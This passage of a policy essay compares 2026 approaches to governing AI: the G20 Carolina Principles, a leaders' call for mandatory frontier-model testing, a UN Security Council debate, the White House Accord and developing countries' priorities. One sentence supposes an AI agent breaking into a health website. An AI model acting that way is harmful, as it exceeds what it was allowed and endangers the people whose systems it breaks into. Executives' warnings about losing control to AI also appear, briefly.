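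On adoption, the ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate", and to limit new regulation to novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address. The health regulator would therefore remain in charge of the scan reader. If the law assumes that a medical device stays the same after approval, but the vendor changes its software every month, a new rule could fill the gap.

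Frontier models are harder to regulate by sector, because no sector's regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen. A government could cite the principle about gaps to justify a new law on such models, or even a new agency.

Press summaries describe the principles as stricter than they are. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report, says the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Neither the principles nor the longer statement that the G20 (2026) ministers issued the same day contains that request. The preference for existing frameworks discourages new agencies but does not rule them out.

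The stricter version matches what Washington wanted. The day before the agreement, Stan reported that the United States would ask the G20 not to build new institutions for governing AI, and that Canada would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. The negotiators may have dropped the American request, or officials may have described to reporters the text they wanted rather than the one agreed.

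Another principle is that governments should consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors". A regulator following it would count the deaths that a review might cause by delaying adoption, as well as those it might prevent. But the ministers did not say how much weight to give delay, and they described the adoption they want as "trustworthy, secure, and timely".

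The ministers also aim to update rules when new evidence shows they no longer suit the technology. That could mean loosening a rule that has proved unnecessary, or tightening one after an AI agent breaks into a health website.

Two of the principles support international cooperation directly. The ministers want standards, including international ones, that specify a result and let companies choose how to reach it. They also support voluntary sharing of knowledge and skills. In their longer statement, they suggest using AI to compare countries' standards and test data, which could reduce duplicate testing.

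The Americans and Europeans agree that AI adoption depends on public trust. The EU's position in Geneva was that there will be "no adoption without trust in the technology", and Kratsios had told the New Delhi summit much the same. The EU relies mainly on safeguards to build that trust, while the Carolina Principles mention digital literacy, training and technical education. Neither side has shown that its method gets more people to use AI.

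The sentence on national sovereignty looks like a compromise. It calls for members to develop their own policies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". Kratsios could be happy with the first part and Canada with the second.

All the G20 members endorsed the principles, according to Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. The members include China, which requires a security assessment before companies release most public chatbots, and the EU, which has the AI Act. Neither had to repeal anything to endorse the principles, so the wide agreement is weak evidence that the world has accepted the American view of regulation.

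The Carolina Principles are also a case of international coordination, organised by the government that rejects global governance. Ministers from rival countries agreed on a common approach, and each country kept its power to decide. The G20 cannot compel anyone to follow the principles, but Stan expects national governments to cite their language when making rules at home, so the text could still influence laws. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

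### Leaders who want compulsory tests

On 21 September, less than three weeks after the Chapel Hill meeting, another group of leaders asked for much more in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

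The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call governments together when models reach a dangerous level of ability. They do not ask for it to have the power to ban a model.

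Mandatory testing would be a form of central control if one authority in each country ran it, and it would amount to prior approval if a model had to pass before release. The text does not specify either condition. It applies to frontier models, so it would affect the scan reader only if the maker had built it on one.

Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye belong to the G20 and also signed this call. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU had joined Pax Silica in June. Their leaders evidently think that a country can promote AI adoption, buy American chips and still require tests of the most capable models. The first list of signatories did not include Britain, France or India, nor the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models.

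### The Security Council debate

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that September, compared with five speeches four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the Council that month, argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise.

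The UN Security Council is the only forum discussed here that can impose obligations on every UN member. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, and France had called the meeting as a briefing.

The heads of two rival American companies asked the Council for safeguards. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI".

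Their proposals were more modest than their warnings. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested three areas for cooperation:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for governments to assess frontier models and verify that others are keeping their commitments
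- common standards for testing models, with a system for notifying governments of AI incidents that matter to global security

Altman also asked for common standards and fast incident reports. He wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other about new weaknesses. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe.

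Nearly all of this is coordination, in which governments would share tests and warnings and each would decide what to do about them. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be a binding rule, but most countries have already promised not to make biological weapons. Verification is the hardest part, for the same reasons that AI development is hard to inspect.

Altman and other executives had supported the administration's hands-off approach in Chapel Hill three weeks earlier, according to The Star. His two positions are compatible if he wants few rules for people who use AI and common tests for the small number of companies that build frontier models. A less generous explanation is that he adjusts his message to suit his host.

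Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, worried more about concentrated power. His company was the victim of the July attack, and he suggested requiring developers to share full records of what their agents did. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI and warned against basing decisions on frightening stories.

Kratsios refused any new structure, telling the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global governance. He accepted international dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Governments could begin to exchange incident reports without a new institution, but common tests would need at least a small staff to maintain them.

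Britain took nearly the opposite view. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the companies' leaders were admitting that the world could not rely on them to prevent disaster, and "they are right". His government wants a single set of global standards for safe AI development. In a similar debate a year earlier, Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy had told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations' summary. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy and said the international community must now regulate it.

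China supported shared governance of AI but criticized American-led groups. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming a "clique" that forces others to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes his remarks as a call for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose oversight within the UN.

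China risks little by taking this position, since it can veto anything the Council proposes. Open models help poorer countries adopt AI cheaply, but they are hard to oversee strictly because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Within three days of the debate, the United States and China had made a small agreement of their own. They will set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a regular dialogue was due to begin by November.

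So the two governments least likely to accept a common regulator have agreed to warn each other. The agreement only slightly weakens Thierer's prediction that no major power will restrict itself, because a warning leaves both sides free to build what they like. It also does nothing for Australia and other countries that need such warnings.

### The White House Accord and Britain's plan

In late September, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) points out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this put him at odds even with Xi Jinping. Yet on 29 September, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

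Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The EU had a similar problem when its technical standards fell behind the AI Act.

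The Accord may still have more practical effect than any of the international texts. It covers several leading developers, includes dates, and comes from a government that had blocked one company's models in June. If the audits make models safer, a Kenyan hospital that uses those models will also benefit, although Kenya has no say in what the auditors look for.

Early in November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The Accord is consistent with both statements because companies accept duties that no law imposes. A company could therefore also withdraw without breaking a law.

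Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Miliband said it would put control of AI at the centre of the group's discussions. Britain can build on the Carolina Principles, because every member has already supported international standards. Washington might therefore accept common methods for testing frontier models. Compulsory tests would be much harder to agree on, since the G20 works by consensus and one member can block a text.

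### What developing countries want

Kratsios argued in New Delhi that a focus on safety and speculative risks cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. The consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, offer some evidence on what governments consider most urgent. Governments ranked "capacity-building" first, while most other groups, such as companies and civil society organisations, ranked safety first. The governments included those of rich countries, so the ranking is only a rough guide to what poorer ones think.

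The UN panel's definition of capacity includes computing infrastructure, trained people, and governments that can both regulate AI and use it in public services. The panel also argues that countries need to be able to influence how others develop AI. The most basic requirement is an internet connection, and 2.2 billion people are still offline.

Chatham House describes similar obstacles. Companies in the United States and China control most of the advanced chips, computing power and AI expertise, and other countries often have to choose between closed American systems and open Chinese ones. In New Delhi, Kratsios himself listed the cost of data centres, chips and power, and a shortage of technical skill, as obstacles. Neither list includes safety rules. A rural clinic with no digital scanner and unreliable power cannot use an AI tool that reads scans, however lax the law is.

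Some leaders of developing countries also want stricter safety rules. Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the call for mandatory testing, which includes a promise not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI. Liberia's ambassador warned the Security Council that hesitation now could lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe". Three countries don't represent more than a hundred, but their support is hard to explain if safety rules mainly serve to exclude developing countries.

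Kratsios's argument is stronger for companies in poorer countries that want to sell AI abroad. A start-up in Nairobi would find it harder than Google to afford complying with several sets of foreign rules. In Geneva, Costa Rica supported a remedy called "minimum viable interoperability", which countries would put in place by 2027. They would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways to test AI in many languages. Chatham House thinks that common test methods could spare developers from paying repeatedly for the same certification. This would help the start-up even if no country relaxed its safety rules.

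Controls that governments justify on national security grounds can exclude countries more directly. The American order of June 2026 cut off users in poor countries as well as rich ones. Before the Chapel Hill meeting ended, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology. The accusation is self-serving, but a developing country could reasonably fear the same thing from a club that sells chips only to approved members.

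In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026) criticises the UN's view that every country needs an "irreducible minimum" of its own computers, data and models, with help for developing countries from a proposed multibillion-dollar fund. He argues that countries that copy existing technology will stay a generation behind, and that they should specialise in something new. It would be wasteful for every small country to train a frontier model, but a country that rents everything has no protection if the supplier cuts it off. Helberg's own government had done this to its allies 11 days before he published the essay.

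The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), by Emrys Schoemaker, argues that the American, Chinese and UN models all narrow the choices of states with limited capacity. He favours regional cooperation instead. Chatham House gives early examples of such cooperation. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative is developing models in local languages and charging for services in local currencies. Countries that cooperate this way would still need foreign chips, but they could negotiate for them together and avoid relying on a single supplier.

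Compulsory testing could still prove Kratsios right. Few developing countries have strict AI laws so far, so their firms have had little reason to complain. If every frontier model, and perhaps every product built on one, had to pass a test before release, a developer in Nairobi might have to wait for an evaluator in London or San Francisco. The leaders who signed the call want countries in all regions to have access to "trusted evaluation", but they did not say who would pay for it. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the call does not give poorer countries extra time to comply or set up a fund for them.
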